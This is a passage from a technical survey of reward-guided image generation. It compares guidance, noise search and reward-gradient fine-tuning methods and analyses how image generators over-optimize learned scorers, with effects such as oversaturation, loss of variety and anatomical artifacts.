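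The one-guess method gets a higher average reward than the tilt it was supposed to produce, but it moves more than twice as far from the generator. An exact tilt at that distance would have averaged −0.10, compared with −0.14 for the one-guess method. This isn't exploitation, because the reward is correct for every x. The steering alone causes the loss of closeness to the generator, including the loss of variety in the samples.

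Lowering λ to about 0.45 gives the one-guess method the right mean of 0.67, but its variance is then 0.41 instead of 0.33. A related method replaces the random guess with the single endpoint that noise-free denoising would reach. In this example, its mean is 0.96, which doesn't overshoot, but its variance is only 0.002, so the samples are nearly identical.

### More guesses or a weaker early push

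The sampler takes a weighted average of its k guesses, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. This average can't be farther from the mean than the most extreme guess, and the largest of k normal draws is at most about √(2 ln k) standard deviations from the mean. Dandapanthula and Boffi use this to prove that the results with k guesses stay within a constant times √(ln k) of the results with one. Going from 8 guesses to 64 takes eight times the computation but raises that limit by a factor of only 1.4.

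The limit matters most far from the reward's peak. The error in the one-guess pull grows in proportion to the distance from the peak, while the correction from k guesses is capped, so distant states need exponentially many guesses. Close to the peak, a few guesses could be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this because it gives only an upper bound on how much they help. In a two-dimensional simulation with λ = 3 and the peak 2.5 units from the generator's mean, increasing k didn't help.

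*Reward damping* corrects the strength of the push directly. It replaces λ with

λ / (1 + 2λv),

where v is again the variance of the possible endpoints at that moment. In the one-dimensional example the strength starts at 0.33, reaches 0.5 halfway through denoising and ends at 1. This removes the bias completely for a Gaussian generator with the same variance in every direction, and it takes no extra computation. Nobody knows v for a real image generator, so Dandapanthula and Boffi compute it from an assumed spread σ, which the user tunes by hand.

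### Choosing between separate kinds of image

Damping can't help when the best images lie in a different cluster from the one the sample is heading toward. Suppose a generator produces two well-separated clusters equally often, one on each side of zero, and images in the left-hand cluster score R points lower. Under an exact tilt, a sample lands in the right-hand cluster with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), which is 99.3% for λR = 5. With guidance, it lands there only half the time for any finite number of guesses, because the reward is flat on both sides of zero and the gradient at every guess is therefore zero.

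Best-of-n compares finished images, so it doesn't need the reward to have a slope. It fails only if all n samples land in the left-hand cluster, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n). In a simulation, the success rate was 50.2% for one sample, 93.1% for the best of four and 99.6% for the best of eight. Best-of-n doesn't reproduce the exact tilt either, because its odds depend on n and not on the size of R. If λR were only 0.5, the exact tilt would put 62% of samples in the right-hand cluster, while best-of-eight would still land there 99.6% of the time.

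A flat reward is an extreme case. When Dandapanthula and Boffi instead used a reward with a smooth bump centered in the right-hand half, guidance moved some samples to the better cluster. But it remained weak at long range, because a guess made from a state in one cluster usually stays in that cluster, however high the reward is elsewhere.

### The experiments on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi also steered FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. Two of their rewards were fixed formulas, so errors in a learned scorer played no part. One measured how blue the picture was, and the other measured how bright a circle in the top right was compared with the rest of the picture. With the blue reward, ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur. On a prompt about a welder, it raised the brightness reward by removing the welder. With damping, the fox stayed orange while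 its sweater and the background turned blue, and the welder stayed in the picture.

With ImageReward, ordinary guidance failed to produce the requested split scene of a miner above and below ground, while damped guidance preserved the split. Errors from the reward and from the steering are mixed here, because ImageReward makes mistakes that even an exact tilt would amplify. But the improvement from damping suggests that at least some of the damage came from the steering.

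Dandapanthula and Boffi judge that damping works as well as or better than using eight guesses, with an eighth of the computation per step. But their evidence is four sample pictures per method, and the settings differed between methods. The damped runs used λ = 100, usually with an assumed spread that lowers the early strength to 33, while the eight-guess runs used λ = 50. The sampler also differed noticeably from the procedure in the theorems, because it rescaled every gradient to the same length and applied guidance for only five steps.

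A test of choosing between clusters produced numbers. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward came from a model that answers questions about images. It was the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no" when asked whether the sign clearly showed the word. The average probability of "yes", based on 20 images per method, was:

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
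|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, one guess | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance, eight guesses | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

In the one-guess result, guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, but exploiting a scorer's errors would raise the score, so this looks like a failure of steering alone. Damping fixed the problem, though its lead over no guidance is within the margin of error. Choosing the best of 16 brought all four methods to nearly the same score, which supports the claim that much depends on the starting noise. The same model supplied the reward, made the selection and measured the result, so any error it makes about lettering would go unnoticed.

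### Searching the starting noise

Gradient search over the starting noise scores the finished image, so it doesn't have to guess what that image will look like. Wallace and colleagues introduced their version, DOODL, for this reason. When they used CLIP's gradient on a set of unusual prompts, human labelers judged DOODL's images to match the prompt more often than images made with one-step guidance (by 6%) or no guidance (by 11.3%).

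DOODL's more accurate gradient removes one source of steering error, but it made little difference when the goal was a more beautiful picture. With the LAION aesthetic predictor as the scorer, people preferred DOODL's picture to the original in 58% of comparisons and the original in 31%. When DOODL was compared with ordinary guidance, people preferred DOODL's picture in 48% of 128 comparisons and guidance's in 45%. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the predictor gives higher scores to vivid color and contrast, which don't need precise steering. They also found that DOODL warped objects more often than guidance did.

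A noise search moves samples toward the highest reward it can reach, not toward the reward-tilted distribution. Suppose that in the one-dimensional example the generator outputs its starting noise unchanged. Each gradient step then moves every sample the same fraction of the way toward 1. By the time the mean reaches 0.67, the variance has fallen to 0.11, a third of the exact tilt's variance, and if the search continues, every sample ends at 1. With ReNO's penalty on the length of the noise, which in one dimension is −z²/2 for noise z, every sample ends at 0.67 instead, which matches the tilt's mean but leaves no variance.

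Eyring and colleagues, who developed ReNO, say they don't want the true optimum because it would exploit the scorers. They stop after 50 steps. Optimization didn't reduce variety in their tests. They compared images from 50 starting points for each prompt, and the optimized images differed more from one another than the originals did on both similarity measures. One-step generators produce unusually similar images to begin with, so there was room to improve. A short search in a space with thousands of dimensions may also stop long before searches from different starting points converge.

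Their choice of scorers shows the other fault. On SD-Turbo, a one-step generator, they compared optimizing CLIP's score alone with optimizing a blend of CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. The blend raised the CLIP score by less (0.08, against 0.12 for CLIP alone), but it raised the share of objects with the requested color by more (21.7 points, against 9.7). The generator and the search were the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the scorers. However, BLIP judged the colors, and part of the blend's advantage could come from ImageReward being built from BLIP.

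In a user study, people preferred SD-Turbo's images with ReNO to those without it 77% of the time. ReNO's gradient search against learned scorers thus improved the images in people's judgment, using several scorers, a penalty on the noise and early stopping.

### Leaving the generator's range

Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, and *direct noise optimization* (DNO) adjusts all of that noise as well as the starting noise. With 50 denoising steps, it can adjust about 50 times as many numbers as a search over the starting noise alone, and it raises the reward in fewer optimization steps. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes gradient methods like DNO from noise searches that use no gradient.

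Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, distinguish two kinds of reward hacking that roughly correspond to scorer errors and steering errors. In the first, the reward has a shortcut, and the images score highly while looking like ordinary output. In the second, the images fall outside the range of what the generator normally produces. They demonstrated the second kind with a reward for brightness and the prompt "black duck", and after 50 steps the duck was white. The brightness score was accurate throughout, so the failure occurred because the search had moved too far from the generator's distribution for that prompt.

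Tang and colleagues think the search overshoots because it drifts to noise unlike the random noise the generator was trained on. They therefore cut the noise into short pieces, compare the mean and covariance of the pieces with those of true random noise, and subtract a penalty from the reward when the match is improbably bad. With the penalty, black animals stayed black more often at the same brightness.

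The penalty had a smaller effect with learned scorers. When Tang and colleagues optimized the LAION aesthetic score without it, HPSv2 and PickScore ratings of the same images fell. With it, those ratings held steady while the aesthetic score rose from 5.37 to 8.59 within minutes. Best-of-n reached 6.53 in ten minutes. A gain of more than three points with no increase in the other two preference scores is a warning sign, especially since all three scorers build on CLIP.

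### Close in noise, far apart in images

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that no restriction on the noise can be enough, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. They show pictures of this happening and offer a proof for a simple linear generator, in which each step multiplies the image by θ and adds random noise of standard deviation σ. After many steps, two starting points a distance d apart give image distributions whose divergence is about

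(θ² − 1)d² / (2σ²), for θ > 1.

This can be arbitrarily large if θ is large enough or σ is small enough, which is all the proposition states. With θ = 1.2 and σ = 1, however, it is only 0.22d², because the steps magnify the added noise along with the original difference. The proof therefore shows that closeness in noise guarantees nothing in general, but it doesn't show that real generators behave badly.

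MIRA, their method, penalizes change in the images instead. The ideal penalty is the divergence between the images that the optimized noise z produces and those from the original noise z₀, which nobody can compute. Zhai and colleagues replace it with a quantity available during denoising:

1. At each step, take the generator's estimate of the gradient of log probability, which is proportional to the noise it predicts.
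2. Square its length, multiply by the noise variance at that step, and add up the results over all steps to get S(z).
3. Maximize r − β[S(z₀) − S(z)], where β sets the strength of the penalty.

The bracketed term is a rough substitute for a divergence. A true divergence is never negative, but this term is negative whenever S(z) exceeds S(z₀), and it can be zero for two quite different images. Zhai and colleagues leave open how closely it approximates a true divergence.

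As a separate check, they measured drift with CMMD, a distance between sets of images that is zero for identical distributions. Compared with 900 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, MIRA's images had a CMMD of 0.063 and DNO's 0.281. The scores below come from prompts for 45 animals, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged each method's image against the unoptimized one:

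| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | Wins against the unoptimized image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 5.367 | – | – |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 25.96 | 60% |
| Best-of-50 | 6.111 | 24.07 | 56% |
| DNO | 9.044 | 22.96 | 42% |

DNO had by far the highest aesthetic score and the lowest win rate. With 45 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so none is clearly different from 50%. GPT-4o also had instructions to avoid overly vibrant colors and favor soft, natural light, which counts against the usual look of images optimized for the LAION predictor.

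The human study is stronger evidence. Zhai and colleagues asked 100 volunteers which of two images they would rather get for the prompt, and MIRA beat DNO 80.3% of the time. On the larger generator SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, MIRA won 55.75% of the time. On a one-step version of SDXL, it beat ReNO 63.35% of the time.

Both faults contribute to DNO's failures. When prompted for a picture of a fly, it produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. The LAION predictor ignores the prompt, so including the fly doesn't earn a higher score for matching it. The fly stays in the picture only if the image remains close to the generator's usual output for that prompt, and DNO's search moved away from that output. HPSv2 takes the prompt as input, which may be one reason MIRA's lead was so much smaller on SDXL, though the generator and the prompts also changed.

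MIRA's images also gained only 0.28 points, compared with 3.68 for DNO's, so people may have preferred them simply because the search had changed them less. One could test the penalty itself by stopping DNO when it reached MIRA's score of 5.65 and comparing the images at that point. Zhai and colleagues note that stopping early gives better CLIP scores and lower rewards, but they don't report a human comparison at equal reward. Best-of-50, which gained 0.74 points without any gradient, offers a partial check. When both methods had the same computing time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image to Best-of-50's in only 53% of cases.

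## Fine-tuning an image generator on the gradient of its reward

Instead of searching for one high-scoring image at a time, reward-gradient fine-tuning looks for generator weights θ that maximize the average score

J(θ) = E[ s(G(x_T, c, θ), c) ],

where E averages over the prompts c and the starting noise x_T. Unlike the objective behind the reward-tilted distribution, J includes no charge for moving away from the original generator. Even with a perfect scorer, the highest J would come from a generator that makes the single best-scoring image for each prompt every time.

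### From the score back to the weights

Clark and colleagues call their method DRaFT, for Direct Reward Fine-Tuning, and applied it to Stable Diffusion. That generator denoises a compressed form of the image called a *latent*, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the finished latent into pixels. One training step works like this:

1. Pick a prompt, draw starting noise and run 50 denoising steps.
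2. Decode the finished latent and score the image.
3. Backpropagate from the score through the scorer to the pixels, through the decoder to the latent, and then through the denoising steps, adding up how the weights affected the score at each one.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that raises the score.

Training changes only small added matrices, a technique called *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). A layer that used to multiply its input x by a matrix W now computes

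Wx + BAx,

where A reduces the input to a few numbers and B expands them again. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W has a million entries. With a reduction to eight numbers, as in the smaller DRaFT runs, A and B together have 16,000.

Memory is again the main obstacle. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method, AlignProp. The full denoising chain needs about a terabyte of memory. LoRA halves this, and *gradient checkpointing* brings it down to 15 gigabytes by storing only a few intermediate results, such as the latent at each denoising step, and recomputing the others when the backward pass needs them. Checkpointing roughly doubles the computation per training step.

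### Where each method cuts the gradient

The same weights act at all 50 steps, so the gradient is a sum of 50 terms. Count the steps backward, so that step 1 is the last one and produces the finished latent x₀. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to x₀, Jₛ the matrix of derivatives of step s's output with respect to its input, and Dₜ the matrix of derivatives of step t's output with respect to the weights. For one image, the gradient with respect to the weights is

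g D₁ + g J₁ D₂ + g J₁ J₂ D₃ + … + g J₁ J₂ ⋯ J₄₉ D₅₀.

Treating one of the latents as a constant stops backpropagation there and drops all the terms from earlier in the generation process. The methods differ mainly in where they do this:

| Method | Steps the gradient reaches | What the scorer rates |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All 50 | The finished image |
| DRaFT-K | The last K | The finished image |
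| DRaFT-LV | The last one, repeated with fresh noise | The finished image and re-denoised copies |
| AlignProp | The last K, with K drawn at random from 0 to 50 | The finished image |
| ReFL | One random late step | The rough estimate from that step |

Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL, the first of these methods, along with their scorer, ImageReward. They had checked how early in a 40-step run its scores separated good images from bad ones. Rough estimates of the final image from the first 15 steps all scored low, and the scores clearly separated only after about 30 steps. ReFL therefore stops at a random point in the last ten steps, jumps to the rough estimate x̂₀ and backpropagates through that one jump. To limit overfitting, it alternates these updates with ordinary training on captioned images. On prompts from real users, people preferred its images to those of the original Stable Diffusion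 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons.

DRaFT-LV (low variance) computes extra gradients from each generated image. It adds a little noise to the finished latent, at the noise level of the last step, then removes it, scores the result and computes another gradient. Using two such copies made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1. They added only about 10% more computation because generating the image already takes 50 runs of the network. Clark and colleagues also tried computing the scorer's gradient once and reusing it for the copies, but this made training unstable, possibly because the gradient differs even between images this similar.

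### Why the last step was enough

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 against HPSv2 for 10,000 steps with different values of K:

| Steps the gradient reaches | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.2695 |
| All 50 | 0.3033 |
| Last 30 | 0.3116 |
| Last 10 | 0.3431 |
| Last 5 | 0.3500 |
| Last 1 | 0.3467 |
| Last 1, with DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

This is surprising, since only the full sum is the true gradient of the score. However, the terms from early in the process contain long products of J matrices, which can make those terms explode and swamp the others. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew much longer as K increased, so a real diffusion model can have the problem that Metz and colleagues demonstrated on a simulated robot. Beyond K = 30, the gradient was also nearly perpendicular to the one from the last step alone.

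Clipping the gradient to a very small norm helped the full chain considerably but didn't eliminate the gap, perhaps because the early terms had already distorted the gradient's direction. The clipping level made almost no difference for DRaFT-1.

Training through one step still changes the whole generation process, because every step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues turned on the LoRA matrices for only the last few steps, the images changed little. Substantial changes required having the matrices on for at least 10 to 20 steps, and turning them on early also mattered.

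Researchers disagree about where to cut off the gradient. Xu and colleagues report that keeping only the last step's gradient made training very unstable and gave bad results, so ReFL picks a random step instead. Yet ReFL restricted to the last step is the same algorithm as DRaFT-1. Differences in the two groups' setups might explain their different results. For example, Xu and colleagues trained in half precision, while Clark and colleagues kept the LoRA matrices in full precision.

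Prabhudesai and colleagues also got worse results with a single step. After 100 passes through their training prompts, AlignProp's average HPSv2 reward was 2.91 with K = 1, 3.14 with K = 10 and 3.30 with a random K. The original generator scored 2.74 on the same prompts. These numbers appear to be on a scale ten times that of Clark and colleagues. If so, the gain with K = 1 was less than a quarter of DRaFT-1's, and the AlignProp comparison may reflect how quickly each version learns early in training rather than the highest reward it can reach.

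Both groups agree that backpropagating through the full chain works badly. With AlignProp, doing so through all 50 steps made the generator produce the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts. *Text2Stereo* (2025), which uses AlignProp to train a generator of stereo image pairs, repeats the warning.

### The speed comparison with DDPO

The main alternative in 2023 was DDPO, a policy-gradient method that uses only the scores. It treats each denoising step as a random choice, with a probability p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) that depends on the weights. In the simplest form, given by Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, the estimated gradient from one image is

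s(x₀, c) Σₜ ∇θ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c).

Training makes the steps that led to a high-scoring image more likely. But the scorer gives only one number per image, and every step gets the same credit, so the gradient estimate is noisy and training needs many images.

Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach a score of 7.4. The comparison used corrected results from DDPO's developers, whose original implementation of the aesthetic reward had a bug. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured AlignProp as about 25 times faster than DDPO. With HPSv2 as the scorer and the same four GPUs, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes and DDPO in about 23 hours.

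The size of the advantage thus depends heavily on the scorer and the setup. Both factors are also far smaller than the worst case of roughly 800,000, the number of weights that AlignProp trains. Policy-gradient training presumably avoids that worst case because its random variations are already whole images from a good generator.

AlignProp's images scored higher, and people also liked them better. In a study with 500 responses per question, people chose them over images from the original Stable Diffusion 79.2% of the time for quality and 65.6% for matching the text. People also preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's.

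### What the gain in HPSv2 shows

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old generator, on HPSv2's gradient with DRaFT-LV raised its average HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.3536. That gain is about nine times as large as the gain from switching to Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, which scored 0.2786, the highest in the comparison among generators trained without reward gradients. HPSv2's accuracy on ordinary images is weak evidence that it is accurate on images that score this far above them.

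Clark and colleagues trained against one scorer and tested with another to see how much of the gain carries over. Training on PickScore achieved about a fifth of the HPSv2 gain that came from training on HPSv2 itself, raising the score to only 0.2870. Changing the training prompts reduced the gain much less. A generator trained on HPSv2 with the Pick-a-Pic prompts scored 0.3349 on the HPSv2 benchmark, keeping 78% of the gain.

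Most of the improvement in HPSv2 is therefore specific to HPSv2, but that doesn't mean four fifths of it is exploitation. The two scorers learned from different people's choices and may reward different things that people really like. In a side-by-side comparison on animal prompts, HPSv2 favored more colorful and less photorealistic pictures. Training on PickScore may also have changed the generator less.

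The shared fifth may not be a real improvement either. Both scorers started from the same version of CLIP and may share some of its errors, so training on one could raise the other's score without making the pictures better. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to rate images from both runs at several stages of training.

### From better pictures to near-copies

Fine-tuning with the LAION predictor and 45 animal names improved the pictures at first, but the generator eventually produced near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking and see it as a sign of flaws in the scorer.

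The collapse is partly due to the objective. Because the predictor ignores the prompt, J is highest when the generator responds to all 45 animal names with the one picture that the predictor scores highest. This defeats the true aim, since someone who asks for a rabbit wants a rabbit, and probably wants different rabbits on different occasions. But it could happen even if the predictor rated every picture correctly. A scorer that took the prompt into account would remove the incentive to ignore the animal's name, but not the incentive to draw each animal the same way every time.

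Clark and colleagues saw a similar decline with rewards that involved no learned judgment. One measured how much an image changes after JPEG compression and decompression. Training to maximize that change produced pictures full of fine texture, as intended. With too much training, the texture took over and the pictures lost much of their meaning, and one octopus had more than eight arms. This happened because training moved the generator too far from its original images to maximize a quantity that was never meant to be the only goal. The reward was an exact formula, so there were no scorer errors to exploit.

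The same pattern appeared a third time with CLIP's score as the reward. Training on how well the image matched "a raccoon washing dishes" raised the score as intended, but image quality got worse after many steps.

### Detail in plain drawings and cat-like texture on a mouse

A generator can also apply a popular style where it doesn't belong. For their largest run, Clark and colleagues combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor. The original Stable Diffusion followed the raccoon prompt less than half the time, while the fine-tuned model almost always did. But the fine-tuned model sometimes produced detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Detail probably raised the scores on most training prompts, so the model generally learned to add it.

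In another experiment, Clark and colleagues trained the generator to fool a ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. They gave the generator a prompt such as "mouse" and used the logarithm of the classifier's probability for "cat" as the reward. The generator learned to give the mouse cat-like texture while leaving its shape mostly unchanged, and did much the same with a bear and a dog. Clark and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies more on texture than on shape, as Geirhos and others had found in 2019.

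A pixel search for the same label would normally add a faint pattern that people can't interpret. Here the change was visible and related to cats, probably because the optimizer could change only the generator's weights, and a generator trained on photographs produces fur much more readily than static. The image prior changed the kind of error the optimizer found but did not prevent it from finding one. However, the evidence consists of sample pictures, and Clark and colleagues did not measure how often people would still recognize the mouse.

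### The remedies tried with DRaFT

To measure overfitting to the scorer, Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and checked how well the generator did on PickScore. They compared three ways of reducing it:

- *LoRA scaling* multiplies the added matrices by a number α below 1 after training, so that each layer computes Wx + αBAx. With α = 0 this is the original generator.
- *Early stopping* uses a version of the generator saved partway through training.
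- *A KL penalty* subtracts β‖ε̂ − ε̂₀‖² from the reward during training, where ε̂ is the noise that the fine-tuned generator predicts at the last denoising step and ε̂₀ is the original generator's prediction.

LoRA scaling worked best, keeping PickScore higher for a given HPSv2 score. It is also the most convenient of the three, because a user can change α at any time, while each value of β requires a new training run. Clark and colleagues used α = 0.75 for the sample images from their largest run.

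PickScore is related to HPSv2, so the test can miss errors that the two share. The test applied the KL penalty only to the last denoising step, and a penalty on every step might have done better.

None of this directly addressed the lack of variety, so they tried two other remedies with the LAION predictor. The first was *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the scorer each time it rates an image, so that the generator couldn't rely on one particular weakness. Even with 95% of the scorer switched off, the generator still collapsed. A linear scorer shows why this might happen. Randomly dropping its inputs makes individual gradients noisier, but their average still points in the same direction, and the generator follows that average over many training steps.

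The second remedy added a reward for differences between images in the same batch, measured first by raw pixel distance and then by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Neither measure worked well. A large weight on LPIPS made the images more varied but lowered the aesthetic score, and some images became overly stylized.

### Reward gradients in newer generators

Many image generators since 2024 use *flow matching*, a close relative of diffusion. The network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image, and generation adds up many small moves. Backpropagating through these moves runs into the same problems of memory and exploding gradients. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids these problems by first generating the image without storing what the backward pass would need,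 then rerunning a few selected steps and computing gradients through only those.

The simplest version of their method keeps terms of the earlier sum from throughout the process but removes all the J matrices, leaving g D₁, g D₁₀ and so on for the selected steps. The result has no long products that could explode. A second version allows one J matrix per term, to retain some of the effect of early steps on later ones.

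Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three recent generators against a later version of HPSv2. On FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.302 to 0.413 with the best version of their method and to 0.390 with DRaFT-LV. PickScore and ImageReward also rose, although neither was used in training.

The GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.70 with their best version and to 0.68 with DRaFT-LV. This is stronger evidence of a real improvement, because GenEval checks for the requested objects, not how attractive the picture is. Eyring and colleagues found the opposite on SANA-Sprint, where fine-tuning on a blend of preference scorers lowered GenEval. The generators, the scorers and the amount of training all differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

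*VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains an additional network to supply the gradient. This network predicts the average final reward from a half-denoised image, and its gradient guides every denoising step directly. A penalty keeps each step close to what the original generator would have done. The final reward doesn't need to be differentiable, because the gradient comes from the added network.

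Jia and colleagues use a similar idea for generators that need only two steps. DDPO works poorly there because the second step is deterministic, so the policy gradient covers only the first. They instead train a differentiable stand-in for the reward, which rates latents directly, and keep updating it as the generator changes. Both methods supply gradients for rewards that aren't differentiable. The generator can then exploit errors in the stand-in as well as in the reward, so the continued updates are important.

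Researchers also fine-tune video generators with reward gradients. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), VADER does this with truncated backpropagation, while T2V-Turbo avoids backpropagating through a long chain of steps by training generators that need only one.

Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, introduced a method called SERF and compared it with others at nearly equal reward. SERF generates an image, computes the score's gradient g once, and adds fresh noise to the image at several levels. At each level it trains the new velocity toward

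v₀ + g,

where v₀ is the original generator's velocity for that noisy image. This reuses one gradient for several copies, which was unstable in Clark and colleagues' experiments, but here every target stays tied to the original generator.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and picked versions with similar scores. The comparison included Adjoint Matching, a method designed to reach the reward-tilted distribution. Diversity is the average difference between images for the same prompt, as measured by another network:

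| Method | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 21.54 | 0.97 | 0.290 | 0.128 |
| DRaFT-LV | 23.42 | 1.04 | 0.274 | 0.063 |
| Adjoint Matching | 23.31 | 1.43 | 0.293 | 0.059 |
| SERF | 23.45 | 1.21 | 0.297 | 0.095 |

DRaFT-LV halved diversity and matched the prompts less well than the original generator, as measured by CLIP score. SERF reached the same PickScore with a slightly higher CLIP score than the original and lost about a quarter of the diversity. All the methods used gradients from the same scorer and gained about the same reward, so the differences in side effects come from how each one uses the gradient. Adjoint Matching targets the reward-tilted distribution, but its images were still the least varied of all. Every measure in the table comes from a network, and Passaro and colleagues did not ask people which images they preferred.

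## What generators learn to do to please a scorer

A generator that has learned to exploit a scorer usually produces pictures that share a visible style, such as oversaturated color, crowded detail or a face looking straight at the viewer. It seldom produces images that look like static. Generators trained by reinforcement learning on scores, without the scorer's gradient, develop such styles too.

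### Hidden patterns and visible habits

Exploitation in images takes two main forms. One is the adversarial pattern, which raises the score through content that people barely see or can't make sense of. The other is the visible habit, a feature that people often like in moderation but that keeps raising the score after they have had enough of it.

Training against a scorer can make a generator's images worse even if the scorer ranks ordinary images perfectly. Let z be the color saturation of a picture, and suppose people's liking for it is 2z − z², which peaks at z = 1. If ordinary images are spread evenly between z = 0 and z = 0.5, the best-fitting linear scorer has a slope of 1.5 and ranks every pair of them correctly. An optimizer following that score improves the picture until z = 1 and then makes it worse. At z = 2, people like the picture only as much as they would at z = 0, but the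 score is still rising at the same rate.

One way to tell the two forms apart is to ask whether people would like a small amount of whatever raised the score. Richer color often passes this test. Static fails it because no amount of static improves a picture, and the faint changes that made AlexNet label photographs "ostrich" fail it too.

Some cases are hard to classify as either adversarial patterns or features people like. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image generators, describes research that traced some reward hacking to the sampler. Samplers that add too much fresh noise leave traces of it in the finished picture, and a scorer may reward those traces as fine texture. The noise looks like an adversarial pattern, but people do like texture.

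### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared what different scorers teach the same generator. They trained Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek model that both interprets and generates images, for about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without using any scorer's gradient. They tried four rewards:

- HPSv2, which they call HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things the prompt names
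- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and the detector together

During training they also tracked scorers that were not part of the reward, including DeQA, a measure of image quality. The single rewards had these effects:

| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, LAION aesthetic score | Object detector, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated color |
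| Object detector | Object detector | HPS, LAION aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, LAION aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the objects |

The HPS run's measurements collapsed soon after step 1,200. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colors stayed oversaturated. PickScore and two other general measures didn't rise consistently under any of the four rewards.

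All four runs also produced structural artifacts. Tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, people had duplicate limbs, and in one picture a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out whether scorers penalize such flaws, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one flawed picture for the same prompt. Accuracy counts a tie as half:

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
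|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so HPS did no better than chance. Most of these scorers seem insensitive to the artifacts, though Hong and colleagues describe the artifacts as a loophole that the generator exploits. If drawing a third arm is equally likely to raise or lower HPS, a generator can't gain much by drawing one. But the reward also doesn't penalize damage to the anatomy when training changes the image to improve its color. The artifacts may then be a side effect of the generator exploiting something else in the picture. The LAION predictor is different, since it gave the flawed image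 the higher score in 58% of pairs.

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It asks an open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and computes

p(no) / [p(yes) + p(no)]

from the probabilities of the two answers. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the wording of the question changes. An automatic procedure collects images that the current wording gets wrong, has a language model propose better wordings, and keeps the ones that work best. About 200 labeled images were enough for this. The comparison on the 202 pairs favors ArtifactReward somewhat, because it is the only scorer in the table designed for the job.

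Adding ArtifactReward to the training reward made pictures more realistic in every run, as judged by GPT-4o on a benchmark called WISE. Hong and colleagues tested two sizes of Janus-Pro, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Reward | Realism, 1B | With ArtifactReward | Realism, 7B | With ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
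| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Pictures also matched their prompts slightly better in most runs. Beauty ratings usually fell when the reward included HPS, as one would expect if excess color had partly accounted for the earlier ratings. In the smaller model's HPS run, for example, they fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

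Despite its artifacts, the smaller generator became more realistic overall under every reward, even without ArtifactReward. The larger one lost realism when trained on HPS or the detector alone. HPS training also lowered its prompt match from 0.43 to 0.42 while raising its beauty rating from 0.55 to 0.65. A better generator may have more quality to lose. However, GPT-4o is also a learned judge and could miss the same flaws as the scorers.

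### Writing the number instead of drawing the animals

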